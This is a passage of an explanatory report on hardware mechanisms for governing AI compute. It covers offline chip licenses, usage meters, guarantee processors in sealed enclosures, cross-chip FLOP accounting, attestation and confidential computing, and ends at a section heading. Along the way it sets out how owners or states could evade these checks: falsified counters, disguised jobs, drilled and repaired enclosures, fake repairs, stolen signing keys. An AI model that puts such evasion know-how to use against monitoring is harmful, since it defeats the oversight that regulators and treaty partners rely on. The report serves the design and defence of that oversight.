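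A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, the chip sends it to the authorizer, and the authorizer returns a license valid only for that number. The block checks the license's signature, increases its allowance, and then subtracts one for every operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the work, and the chip's calculations come out wrong.

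Attackers usually need to find only one flaw, but Petrie's design aims to make them defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the ordinary circuits interwoven with them. Laboratories can edit a finished chip with a focused beam of ions, but the features of the most advanced chips are smaller than most of these tools can resolve, and each chip would need thousands of successful edits. The blocks store only the authorizer's public key, wired permanently into the circuit, so there is no secret for an attacker to extract.

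The random numbers prevent an owner from reusing licenses. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each needed two licenses per block per day, they would use about 36 trillion licenses in five years. With 128-bit random numbers, the chance that a new number matches any of the earlier ones would be only about 1 in 10^25.

Petrie would mix several kinds of block on the same chip, so that one discovery could not unlock them all. Some would replace the random number with a counter, and some would use a different type of cryptography in case quantum computers break the usual one. A few would use no cryptography and instead share 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer. Each license would have to reveal 50 of those bits, chosen at random. After 100 licenses, at worst half the bits would be public. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits for a new license, which would take about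 a year at one guess per second.

Ansari sees the redundancy as the design's strength, but points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-resistant boundary around them. The main alternative puts the meter in a separate guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure.

### What half a percent leaves out

The blocks would take up very little of the chip. Engineers have built circuits that check a common type of digital signature using fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

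This is a share of the transistors, not of the area, which also depends on the wiring and the type of transistor. It excludes the connections that carry random numbers and licenses between the blocks and the edge of the chip. Even if the true figure were several times higher, silicon area would not stop anyone from building the mechanism.

Design time is a more serious problem. Signals in a processor have to arrive within a fraction of a nanosecond, and Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra circuits could complicate the physical layout, although designers could put them where the timing is less tight. Auditors would then have to confirm that no useful route through the chip avoids the blocks. One hardware security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to put security ahead of performance.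 These companies are competing to release the fastest chip, and tightening an AI chip's security can mean delaying or redesigning the whole product, since the same chip has to do the computing and the checking.

The redundancy that frustrates an attacker also creates more ways for the chip to fail an honest owner. If one faulty block is enough to spoil a calculation, all 10,000 have to work. For no more than one chip in 1,000 to fail this way over its life, each block could have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of failing. Manufacturers already rescue some defective chips by disabling the bad sections before sale, which might limit the effect on yield (the share of chips that leave the factory usable), but would not help with a block that fails after three years in a data center. A design mistake would be worse, because every chip would have it and no update could change the circuit. Petrie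 expects the usual methods for testing chip components to keep this risk under control.

A false shutdown could also start outside the chip. Petrie suggests making licenses valid for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken network link, and keeping backup satellite links or couriers with storage devices. Long licenses would not help after a power cut, because the allowances reset to zero and every block needs a new license before the chip can compute. If somebody destroyed every copy of the authorizer's signing keys, the chips would stop permanently. A thief who copied the keys could issue unlimited licenses. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

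The volume of licenses is also a problem. The million chips in the earlier example would need 20 billion signatures a day, or more than 230,000 a second. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes among its open research questions how to handle licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips and how much computation each license should allow. Smaller allowances give a regulator tighter control but make owners renew more often.

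### Counters that chips already have

A regulator that only wants to know how much computing a company has done can meter the chip without locking it. The H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and the data it exchanges with other chips. Ansari describes adapting these counters as the cheapest of the three approaches to metering, because the hardware exists, and also the weakest against a dishonest owner. Engineers designed the counters to find faults and improve performance, tasks that give them no reason to falsify the readings. A company close to a legal limit might have a reason, and software can reach the counters through the firmware.

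Ansari would therefore use existing counters for domestic regulation, where companies mostly cooperate, and save guarantee processors for international agreements. The EU's AI Office could benefit from the counters fairly soon, because it could compare the chips' totals with developers' own estimates.

What a usage meter should count depends on the rule it enforces. Petrie's firmware counts clock cycles because every AI chip can do so and the aim is only to switch chips on or off. But a clock ticks at much the same rate whether the chip is multiplying numbers or waiting for data, so a cycle count can't show whether training a model took more than 10^25 FLOP. Counting operations comes closer, but someone still has to add up the readings from thousands of chips and leave out unrelated jobs, which requires knowing how developers train models.

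*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) favors running the usage meter on the small reprogrammable processors that many AI chips already contain for management and security. These processors have direct access to the chip's state, and they are harder to tamper with because they sit on the same piece of silicon as the rest of the chip.

### No public prototype

No working prototype of offline licensing on an AI chip is publicly known, in firmware or in silicon. In April 2026, Ansari rated both on-chip metering and embedded off switches as needing research and development, and cited an earlier assessment that found no functional prototypes. The closest recent work may be *WADJET* (2026), but it concerns authorizing whole computing jobs on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, rather than metering data center GPUs.

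The absence is most striking for the firmware version. In April 2024, Petrie roughly estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, so both could have been finished by the end of that year. Petrie also thought the job was probably simpler than limiting cryptocurrency mining, as Nvidia did in 2021, because a license meter doesn't have to recognize what kind of work the chip is doing. The estimate may be wrong, since Petrie had no access to Nvidia's private design details, and outsiders can't easily test it because only the manufacturer can sign firmware that the chip will run.

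### The dispute over kill switches

Supporters like these controls because they could enforce a rule after the chip is sold. Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, proposed time-limited licenses alongside location checks as a defense against smuggling, and called for international cooperation on licensing GPUs. That proposal goes further than the Chip Security Act, which says it does not require a kill switch. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for firmware that would disable or limit a chip in an unauthorized place. It concedes that this would not provide perfect security, but claims that fewer smuggled chips would work. Petrie adds a commercial argument, which is that governments might let manufacturers sell licensed chips to customers who can't buy chips now.

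Nvidia rejects the idea of building such controls into chips. In the summer of 2025, after the United States lifted export restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether its chips had back doors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Nvidia denied that they did, and its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., then set out the company's position in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

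Reber called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of the switch could turn off equipment that other people depend on. Nvidia's GPUs are in CT scanners and air traffic radar as well as data centers. He cited the Clipper chip, in which researchers found fundamental flaws, and argued that the mere existence of a government back door weakened users' confidence. He also rejected the comparison with a phone's "remote wipe" feature, which is optional and controlled by the user, and likened a permanent switch in a GPU to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

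Part of this argument does not apply to the licensing proposals. Reber mainly objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, and a published licensing system would not be secret, although owners could not refuse it. It also needs no channel for outsiders to reach into the chip. The warning about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Petrie's blocks remove that weakness from the chip, but the signing keys are still outside it, and losing or leaking them could affect every chip that depends on them. Splitting the keys among several parties makes theft harder but also lets more parties hold up a renewal.

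Eight months before Nvidia's post, CNAS (2024) had offered a different defense, arguing that similar mechanisms are already in wide use. Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centers are uncompromised, and an iPhone's hardware stops its owner from installing unauthorized apps. The Google example is weak support because Google is checking its own machines. The iPhone is a better comparison because it restricts its buyer and the restriction isn't optional. The comparison is still limited, because an iPhone can make calls after it rejects an app, and the company that sold the phone also set the rule.

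A critical essay by struct (2024) likens the proposals to digital rights management, which tries to stop buyers from copying films and games. Determined owners have broken many such systems. That is a bad sign for a firmware lock, because one published exploit could open it on every chip of the same model. The comparison fits Petrie's later design less well, because a smuggler who disables the blocks on one chip unlocks only that chip, whereas a film unlocked once can be copied for everybody.

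The political objection may outlast the technical ones. Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for one country to hold the power to disable their chips remotely, and notes that nobody has designed in detail a system for sharing that power. China's questions about the H20 are early evidence for this view. Chinese officials were suspicious of the chip even though Nvidia said it had no off switch, and they would have more reason to avoid a chip openly sold with one.

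### The engineering work

Firmware engineers could build the first version, but only with a chipmaker's cooperation. They would have to write the meter and the license check, find protected memory for the records, and make sure an interrupted update doesn't leave a working chip unlicensed. Petrie wants auditors and attack testers outside the manufacturer to review the result, because a company might prefer a cheap mechanism that never inconveniences its customers.

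Security blocks need chip designers who can fit them into a crowded processor without slowing it down. Specialists in cryptographic circuits would design the signature checker and the random number generator. The generator is particularly hard to judge because its output can pass a randomness test and still be predictable to someone who knows how the circuit behaves at high temperature or low voltage. Independent laboratories would also have to take apart a sample of finished chips and compare the circuits with the approved design to detect changes made during manufacture.

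Before manufacture, verification engineers can simulate a block through millions of cases, run it on an FPGA, or use formal verification to prove mathematically that it obeys its specification in every case. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports that the security logic on AI chips' built-in processors appears to have been formally verified already, so chip companies probably employ people who can do this. The specification would have to require that the block never work without a license and never refuse a valid one.

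Reliability engineers would estimate how often the second error happens in service. They speed up aging by running chips in hot ovens, vary the voltage, and use the failures to predict how a design will hold up over years. For an off switch, they would also have to simulate failures outside the chip, such as a data center losing power on the same day that the licensing service is down.

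## Sealed enclosures and guarantee processors around AI chips

An offline license limits how much a chip can compute, whatever the computation is for. States that wanted to cap the size of training runs would need a more selective limit and proof that their rivals were keeping to the cap. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed chip design that could provide this proof. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small second computer that monitors the chip's work. Opening the enclosure would erase the keys used to authenticate the chip's reports.

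The idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. An early outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), set the goal of letting decision-makers change the rules without rebuilding the hardware, which is what "flexible" means here. ARIA then commissioned a longer study. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its limits, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne) covers the engineering. Petrie also designed the licenses and security blocks discussed above.

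In Dalrymple's original proposal, chips would enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves and report nothing to anyone. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, concluded that early versions could not work this way. A chip searching a program for security flaws cannot detect whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. Nobody could justify trusting new hardware enough to skip inspections, and inspectors need a register of who owns each chip and where it is. The revised proposal therefore lets owners prove claims about their chips to others and makes automatic enforcement optional.

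### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor reads data from the AI chip, checks it against a rule and signs a certificate stating the result. The chip's owner can show the certificate to a regulator or another state. A certificate might confirm that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure, the model's design or its training data.

A guarantee processor can be smaller and slower than an AI chip, and its designers could publish its full design without revealing how the AI chip works. The AI chip could in principle check itself, but every verifier would then have to trust a secret design with tens of billions of transistors. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen guarantee processors. They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same code and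 settle disagreements by majority vote. One manufacturer's back door might still disrupt the chip's work, but it would not be enough to falsify a result.

In the preferred design, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. This makes it much harder to feed the guarantee processor false readings, and it lets engineers treat the AI chip as a black box. But the interlock has to keep up with the traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighboring chips and 128 with the wider network, so an interlock is easier to build for the connections farther from the chip.

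Petrie and Aarne therefore think outside engineers should start with the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Modern controllers already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and data center operators can replace them; Amazon, for example, installs its own controllers. Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would be more secure but, like any change to the silicon, would take years longer.

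Changing a rule would require signatures from several parties. For example, seven states might each hold a key, with five signatures needed for a new rule and four for a small adjustment to a number. No state could then impose a restriction alone, but any three could block an urgent security repair that needed five signatures.

### Encrypted links between chips

One chip's work shows little about the whole job, because nearly every AI chip spends its time multiplying matrices. The guarantee processors therefore have to combine their records, and the result is reliable only if nobody can alter the messages in transit.

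Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will send data to which. Each guarantee processor looks up its receivers' public keys, either in a stored table or through an outside body that must approve the connections. It creates a random key for the session, encrypts a copy for each receiver, and uses that key to encrypt everything the chip sends. A chip outside the group never gets the key, so the same system can cap the number of chips in a training run.

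Each sender uses one key for all its receivers because AI chips often send the same data to many others at once. But someone who breaks into one enclosure could read or forge the messages of every chip that sends to it. Some network switches do arithmetic on the data passing through them, so they would need the same protection as the chips.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 doing this itself would use about 0.5 percent of its computing power to encrypt traffic with the wider network, about 3 percent for traffic with neighboring chips, and about 11 percent for memory traffic. Dedicated circuits could reduce this burden.

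### What happens when someone opens the enclosure

When the sensors detect an intrusion, the tamper response erases the secret keys in both processors. The AI chip may still compute, but it can no longer decrypt data from other chips or sign a certificate that anyone would accept. This is enough for verification, because the missing certificates will prompt an investigation, but not enough to prevent forbidden computation, since an owner who no longer cares about certificates could keep using the chip.

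In that case, the response could also destroy the chip. Charged capacitors could send an excessive voltage through critical circuits, a method that would suit existing chips. Antifuses, tiny switches that close permanently, could disable circuits all over the chip, but designers would have to include them from the start. The most experimental option is nanothermite, which burns very hot when a small electrical pulse ignites it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interim Report* that nanothermite could complicate manufacturing and create a safety hazard.

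The tamper response would be a self-contained circuit, separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A guarantee processor runs software, accepts updates and handles outside data, and an attacker could exploit any of these. If the processor could trigger the tamper response, one software flaw might let an attacker in another country destroy thousands of chips. Whoever controlled the updates could do the same.

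This separation addresses only the most alarming version of Nvidia's warning about kill switches. A guarantee processor set up to enforce rules could still block its chip after a bad update, though the chip would survive and a corrected update could restore it. The separation also doesn't prevent accidents. Some enclosures treat an abnormal temperature as a sign of attack, so a cooling failure could trigger a whole room of them at once.

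### Counting FLOP without counting work twice

The most detailed example in Petrie and Aarne is counting the FLOP used to train a model on many chips. Ordinary bookkeeping is easy to falsify. A company with its own data center could claim that 80 percent of its chips were serving users when all of them were training one model, or present one long training run as several unrelated short ones.

Adding up the chips' own totals doesn't work either, because chips pass results back and forth during training, so some operations would be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, B would report 3,000. A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations between them.

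The solution is to keep a separate log entry for each chip. At the start, every chip powers off and on to clear its memory, and its interlock creates a new session number with a count of zero. From then on, every message carries a copy of the sender's whole log. The receiver adds any chips missing from its own log and, for the rest, keeps the higher of the two counts.

In the example, B sends back a log with 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for itself. A has already counted its own 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000. If A had performed another 500 operations in the meantime, it would keep its newer count of 2,500 instead of the 2,000 in B's log. A log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically send each other.

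A developer could still try to hide work by bringing in the results of an earlier run disguised as training data. The interlock would therefore record a hash (a short code that changes if the data changes) of all incoming data. An auditor could later confirm that they had inspected data with that hash. Alternatively, the rules could require outside data to be several months old. If chips stopped at 10^26 FLOP per run and outside data had to be three months old, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10^27 FLOP and would spend more than two years waiting between them.

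The result is the amount of work that could have influenced a model, which may differ from the amount that did. An unrelated job from earlier in the same session would count, while a failed attempt that a chip never sent to the others might not. The method also assumes that each interlock has an accurate count for its own chip. If that count comes from the chip's performance counters, a false reading will spread through the cluster with a valid signature.

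### From logs to automatic checks

FLOP are simple to add up, but checking some other claims, such as a claim that a training run did not involve reinforcement learning, requires interpretation. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to check such claims. These methods differ mainly in how much the developer has to reveal.

The simplest is logging, in which the device stores hashes of the chip's memory at random moments. During an audit, the developer hands over the full memory snapshots, along with the code and data needed to show how each one led to the next. The audit exposes valuable secrets and could take skilled auditors a long time. A less intrusive version would keep the logs sealed unless something went wrong, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or release them only after a delay.

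Software could also classify a job automatically from its power use, memory use and communication. Developers would not have to change their code, but the classifier would make mistakes. A developer might have to reveal a secret project to clear up a false alarm. A dishonest developer could try to disguise a forbidden job, but would risk being caught later, because regulators could run an improved classifier on old logs.

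Under a stricter method, developers declare each mathematical operation and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample to check the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to keep up with one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. They consider this the most valuable research direction, and it is also one of the hardest. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about a gigabyte of declarations every second, so the guarantee processors would have to summarize them in groups instead of each storing a full copy.

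Regulators could avoid much of this by allowing access to the chips only through a programming framework that doesn't offer the forbidden operations. Checking would then be much easier, but developers would have to fit their work to the framework, which may not suit a field that changes its methods every few months.

### How bank security modules detect intruders

Banks have kept cryptographic keys in modules with tamper-responding enclosures for decades. Makers of these modules can have them certified under FIPS 140, a US government standard with four security levels.

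*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier et al., 2019) describes the IBM 4765, a module certified at the highest level. A flexible sheet printed with four layers of fine conductive lines wraps around the circuit board. The lines on the most sensitive layer are at most 0.3 millimeters apart. Hard, opaque resin covers the sheet. A monitoring circuit constantly measures the electrical resistance of the lines and erases the keys if a line breaks.

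The monitoring has to continue when the module has no outside power, so the module needs a battery from the day it leaves the factory, and it loses its keys if the battery dies. Heat or vibration in transit can cause a false alarm, so suppliers typically send modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. The IBM module's permitted operating range is only 10 to 35°C.

Modules with the same rating can be very different inside. HP's Atalla module also reached the highest level, but its mesh had lines a millimeter wide and a much simpler layout. Petrie and Aarne found no public break of the top-rated devices on sale in 2025. Researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model, but they did it through the module's software, and no enclosure would have stopped them. Petrie and Aarne still think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that nobody outside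 government knows what this would cost per device.

### A cover that serves as its own key

Immler and colleagues built a cover that needs no battery, because the module calculates the key from tiny manufacturing differences in the cover each time it starts, rather than storing the key. Engineers call such an object a physically unclonable function, or PUF, because even the manufacturer can't make an exact copy.

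The cover is a flexible circuit board about a quarter of a millimeter thick, folded over an area 14 centimeters square. It has 16 electrodes on one layer and 16 on another, each following a winding path of lines 0.1 millimeters wide. Each electrode on one layer forms a capacitor with each electrode on the other, for a total of 256. Each capacitor consists of about 1,800 tiny crossings, and slight variations in the metal give each one a slightly different capacitance.

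A circuit under the cover compares neighboring capacitors, which removes differences common to a whole production batch and leaves 128 measurements. At the factory, the module turns these into a key, encrypts its secrets and discards the key. At each later start, it measures the cover again and recovers the same key, using error correction to handle small changes. If someone damaged the cover while the power was off, the measurements no longer produce the right key and the secrets stay encrypted. While the module is running, the same sensors monitor for intrusions and can trigger the erasure of any secrets in use.

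The team measured 115 covers. The differences between capacitors varied by about 30 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad), compared with measurement noise of 1.7 femtofarads before averaging. Under ideal conditions, the 128 measurements would provide about 665 bits of randomness, far more than a strong key needs. Measuring a whole cover took about 0.4 seconds with averaging, and the circuit used 0.6 watts.

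The researchers then drilled into several covers. A single 0.3-millimeter hole changed at least 23 of the 128 measurements and, by a cautious estimate, destroyed about 80 bits of the key. When they drilled a 5-millimeter hole and reconnected the cut lines, 18 measurements were still wrong, even though they had made the repair easier than it would be for a real attacker. After a careful repair of a 0.3-millimeter hole, 8 were wrong. The module would still have detected this attack, but so little of the key was missing that an attacker might have been able to guess the missing bits. The researchers concluded that a stronger version would need special materials that are harder to repair.

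The researchers also tested three covers from −20 to 60°C and found that the key could tolerate the changes. Repeated exposure to heat and humidity left most measurements almost unchanged, except in the folded flaps, which had not yet been glued down. These are good results for a laboratory prototype, but it lacked the final layer of resin, and the researchers were aiming for the second-highest FIPS level.

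### Heat, cables and repairs

An AI server is much harder to seal because its enclosure has to let out a lot of heat without leaving a path for tools. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, and a single tray in an Nvidia NVL72 rack holds four Blackwell chips.

In a rough calculation from Petrie and colleagues' interim report, a 700-watt chip behind 2 centimeters of solid copper would be about 42°C hotter than the outside of the copper, which is manageable if a cooler keeps the outside at 20°C. But a tamper-detecting mesh needs insulation between its lines, and insulation conducts heat far less well than copper. At the same heat flow, a tenth of a millimeter of polyimide, the plastic in the cover described above, would add more than 400°C. A mesh like that therefore can't go between the chip and its cooler.

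The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and carry the heat out from there. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall. Air could flow through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, while a radio sensor checks the foam's shape. Both designs are still proposals, and each would need thermal tests with a working chip.

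The number of cables that cross the enclosure depends on how much hardware is inside it. An enclosure around one chip has to let through all of that chip's high-speed connections to neighboring chips, and the data on them needs encryption. An enclosure around a whole rack keeps most of those connections inside, and engineers could probably design it sooner because it can follow standard rack dimensions. But it has more surface to protect, and an intruder who gets through it reaches 72 chips instead of one.

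Repairs make large enclosures even less attractive. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, an enclosure with one chip would have a 5 percent chance of needing a repair within a year, but an enclosure around a rack of 72 would have a chance of more than 97 percent. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that nobody has to open the rack after a few failures. This would work better in Nvidia's racks, where all the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

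The problem doesn't arise for bank modules because their owners don't repair them. Immler and colleagues did not design their unit to be serviced, even by its legitimate owner. An AI data center could also replace a sealed one-chip unit instead of repairing it, but it would then discard an expensive chip whenever a cheap part beside it failed. If technicians are allowed to open enclosures, someone trusted has to watch the repair, reseal the unit and register its new keys. Otherwise, a fake repair would be the easiest way to tamper with a chip.

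### What nuclear inspectors can get from a seal

The International Atomic Energy Agency puts seals on containers of nuclear material and cameras in the rooms around them. When its inspectors return, they check for broken seals and gaps in the footage. The seals only have to reveal tampering, not prevent it, because a state that removed plutonium would need time to make a weapon, and the agency schedules its visits to detect the removal before the state could finish.

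Arms control experts have also had to measure objects that their owners want to keep secret. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that could confirm that a container held weapons plutonium while showing inspectors only a pass or fail result. The owner needed to know that the instrument would not reveal secrets, and the inspectors needed to know that nobody had rigged it, so both had to be able to examine it. The project ended before any inspections took place. A guarantee processor would also have to satisfy both the chips' owner and the inspectors.

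Petrie and Aarne think that seals and round-the-clock cameras would be fairly simple to adapt to data centers, most of which already have cameras. They acknowledge that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but doubt that anyone could open and reseal a large share of a data center's chips unnoticed. If an owner has tampered with 1 percent of 10,000 chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the owner has tampered with only five chips, the chance falls to about 14 percent.

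Whether five compromised chips matter depends on the rule being enforced. They would add almost nothing to a large training run, so a limit on such runs would still hold. But one compromised chip may be enough to steal a model's weights, which the thief can copy immediately. Inspectors who found the broken seal a month later would learn of the theft too late to stop it. For the same reason, seals alone can't prevent a forbidden computation that finishes between two inspections.

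AI chips also need far more maintenance than stored plutonium. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Not every fault requires opening a server, but inspectors would have to distinguish frequent legitimate repairs from tampering.

### Prototypes and products

In an August 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues said work was under way on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, with open-source hardware and software. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. The builders did not intend the proof of concept to meet all the security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a flexHEG prototype that monitors a chip through high-resolution power measurements, but gave no test results.

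TamperSec develops enclosures for AI hardware. A job advertisement posted by jonathan h says they prevent even nanometer-scale changes to a chip. Private Machines sells the ENFORCER SRX1, a sealed server that HashiCorp's *Private Machines* page describes as the first cloud-ready server with the highest FIPS 140-2 certification. Both descriptions are marketing. The server is the more useful precedent because it suggests that a tamper-responding enclosure can be much larger than a bank's module.

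Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time to go into the data centers planned for the rest of the decade. They estimated that a dedicated project would take two to four years if the parts fitted easily into existing servers. Even a project that started when they published in April 2025 would therefore finish between spring 2027 and spring 2029.

### Objections

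Performance is the most immediate concern for an AI company. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily tolerate an overhead of 1 to 2 percent, rising to 5 percent if regulations required it and 20 percent if leaders strongly supported the system. Encrypting traffic between neighboring chips without dedicated circuits could add 3 percent by itself, not counting the enclosure, the second processor or the chips lost to false alarms. If one enclosure in 1,000 gave a false alarm each year, a company with 100,000 of them would lose about two a week.

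The guarantee processor is also a single point of failure, unlike Petrie's thousands of security blocks. Like a flaw in a firmware lock, a flaw in its software could be exploited on every chip that runs that software, and a state that decided to leave a treaty might assign thousands of experts to look for one. Updates can repair such a flaw, but only on chips whose owners install them.

The hardest question is who makes the devices. A separate guarantee processor is easier to audit than one inside the AI chip, but someone could divert AI chips before a factory adds it. Manufacturers could prevent this by pairing the two so that the AI chip won't run without the guarantee processor. A state could also plant a hidden flaw in the enclosure, such as a weakness to a particular laser. Petrie and colleagues propose that experts from rival states review every design decision, take apart randomly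 chosen components and monitor the factories. They accept that early versions would not be fully trustworthy and would need support from inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Monitoring the network instead, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, would avoid much of this problem.

### Who could build it

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years. Mechanical engineers would design the enclosure, and board designers would route power and high-speed signals through its wall without leaving gaps in the mesh. Thermal engineers would work with them from the start, because the cooling system determines where the wall can go. The team would also need data center operators, who know which parts fail and how technicians replace them.

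Sensor engineers would choose the thresholds that distinguish an attack from harmless disturbances, such as a hot afternoon or a passing forklift. They would need to measure hundreds of enclosures over months, in racks full of working chips, to learn how the readings drift. Immler and colleagues' work also required specialists in error-correcting codes and in analog circuits, which measure continuously varying signals. Independent testers would then try to break into the enclosures, preferably with enough units to measure how much faster the tenth attempt is than the first.

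Designing the guarantee processor requires chip designers with security experience. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open design other companies could build into their products would take 10 to 40 person-years, possibly starting from OpenTitan, an existing open-source root of trust. Analyzing current network controllers would take another 2 to 4 person-years. The remaining work is mostly firmware, mathematics and computer science. Recording what the chips compute would take about 24 person-years, and checking those records automatically would take between 4 and more than 10. Knowledge of machine learning matters most for the checking, because someone has to define what reinforcement learning looks like in a list of matrix multiplications.

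## Chips and servers that certify what they are running

Guarantee processors are still at the prototype stage, but many servers on the market can already produce a signed report of the software they have started. This procedure, called attestation, lets companies rent other people's computers without trusting the owner's word about what software is on them. A government could also use it, for example, to check that a developer trained a model with the code and data it declared. The reports would then come from machines whose owner may have a reason to falsify them.

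### From a factory key to a signed report

Attestation starts in the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and a matching public key. The manufacturer also signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

When a server starts, each program measures the next one before handing over control. To measure a program is to compute its hash. A protected register keeps a running record of these measurements. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, because each new value depends on the old one:

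new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Suppose the register starts at 0 and the server loads three programs with measurements a, b and c. The register ends at hash(hash(hash(0, a), b), c). Changing a single character of the first program changes a, and therefore the final value. Loading the programs in a different order also changes the final value. A malicious third program can't delete the evidence, because the second program recorded c before the third one started.

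No earlier program measures the first one, which is why it has to be part of the root of trust.

To request a report, the verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the register's value and returns the signature with its certificate. The verifier can then confirm that the chip is genuine, that it signed the report, and that the report is new. Finally, the verifier compares the register's value with the one approved software would have produced.

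Attestation and secure boot use similar measurements but fail in different ways. Secure boot blocks unapproved software from starting, whereas attestation lets it start and reports it. Attestation also depends on a secret key inside the chip, while secure boot needs only a public one. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that anyone who obtains the secret key can forge the chip's reports.

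Even a genuine report shows only which software is running, not whether it is safe. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that sets security standards, says that a software hash is meaningful only when somebody ties it to something like an audit. If a state forced a cloud company to install a compromised program, customers couldn't tell from the hash alone that it was compromised. The group suggests publishing the programs and entering each release in a public log that nobody can alter later. This doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the code, but an operator could no longer install a malicious version in secret.

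A verifier also has to act on the results, for example by withholding data or a license from a server that fails. A few mistakes can then stop the largest AI computers, which need nearly every component to work. If each of a cluster's 10,000 chips wrongly failed attestation once in 10,000 starts, the whole cluster would pass on only about 37 percent of starts.

### What a trusted execution environment adds

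Attestation lets an outsider check what a server is running, but it doesn't stop the server's owner from reading the data. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. Companies sell this technology as "confidential computing".

Current server CPUs usually do this with confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and cloud companies run many of them on each server. Normally the server's operating system can read everything inside them. The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key the operating system can't access, so the operating system can read only scrambled data. The customer requests an attestation report and sends the data only if the report is satisfactory.

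AI workloads also have to send data from the CPU to a GPU or another AI chip, and the operating system could once read this data on the way. Trusted Computing Group reports that newer AI chips prevent this by supporting an encrypted link that ends inside the confidential virtual machine. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built or announced some version of confidential computing, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

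The most useful feature for governance is that two parties can combine their secrets without showing them to each other. Suppose a regulator has confidential test questions and a developer has confidential model weights. Both sides read the testing program in advance. Each then encrypts its own material so that only this program, running on attested hardware, can decrypt it. The program runs the test and releases a signed result. If the result is a single "pass" or "fail", the regulator has almost no opportunity to extract the weights. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of confidential safety testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

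Attestation could also help ordinary customers. Ruiloba Portilla observes that a company paying for a particular AI model has no cryptographic proof that the provider hasn't switched to a cheaper one. Outsiders also can't prove that the model on sale is the one that passed the developer's safety tests. An attested server could report the hash of the weights it has loaded, and anyone with the hash of the tested model could compare the two.

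TEEs leak some information. According to the Trusted Computing Group, research shows that a malicious operating system can still infer or influence what happens inside a TEE through indirect effects called side channels. The software that reduces this leakage may itself need attestation and an audit.

### A certificate for one training run

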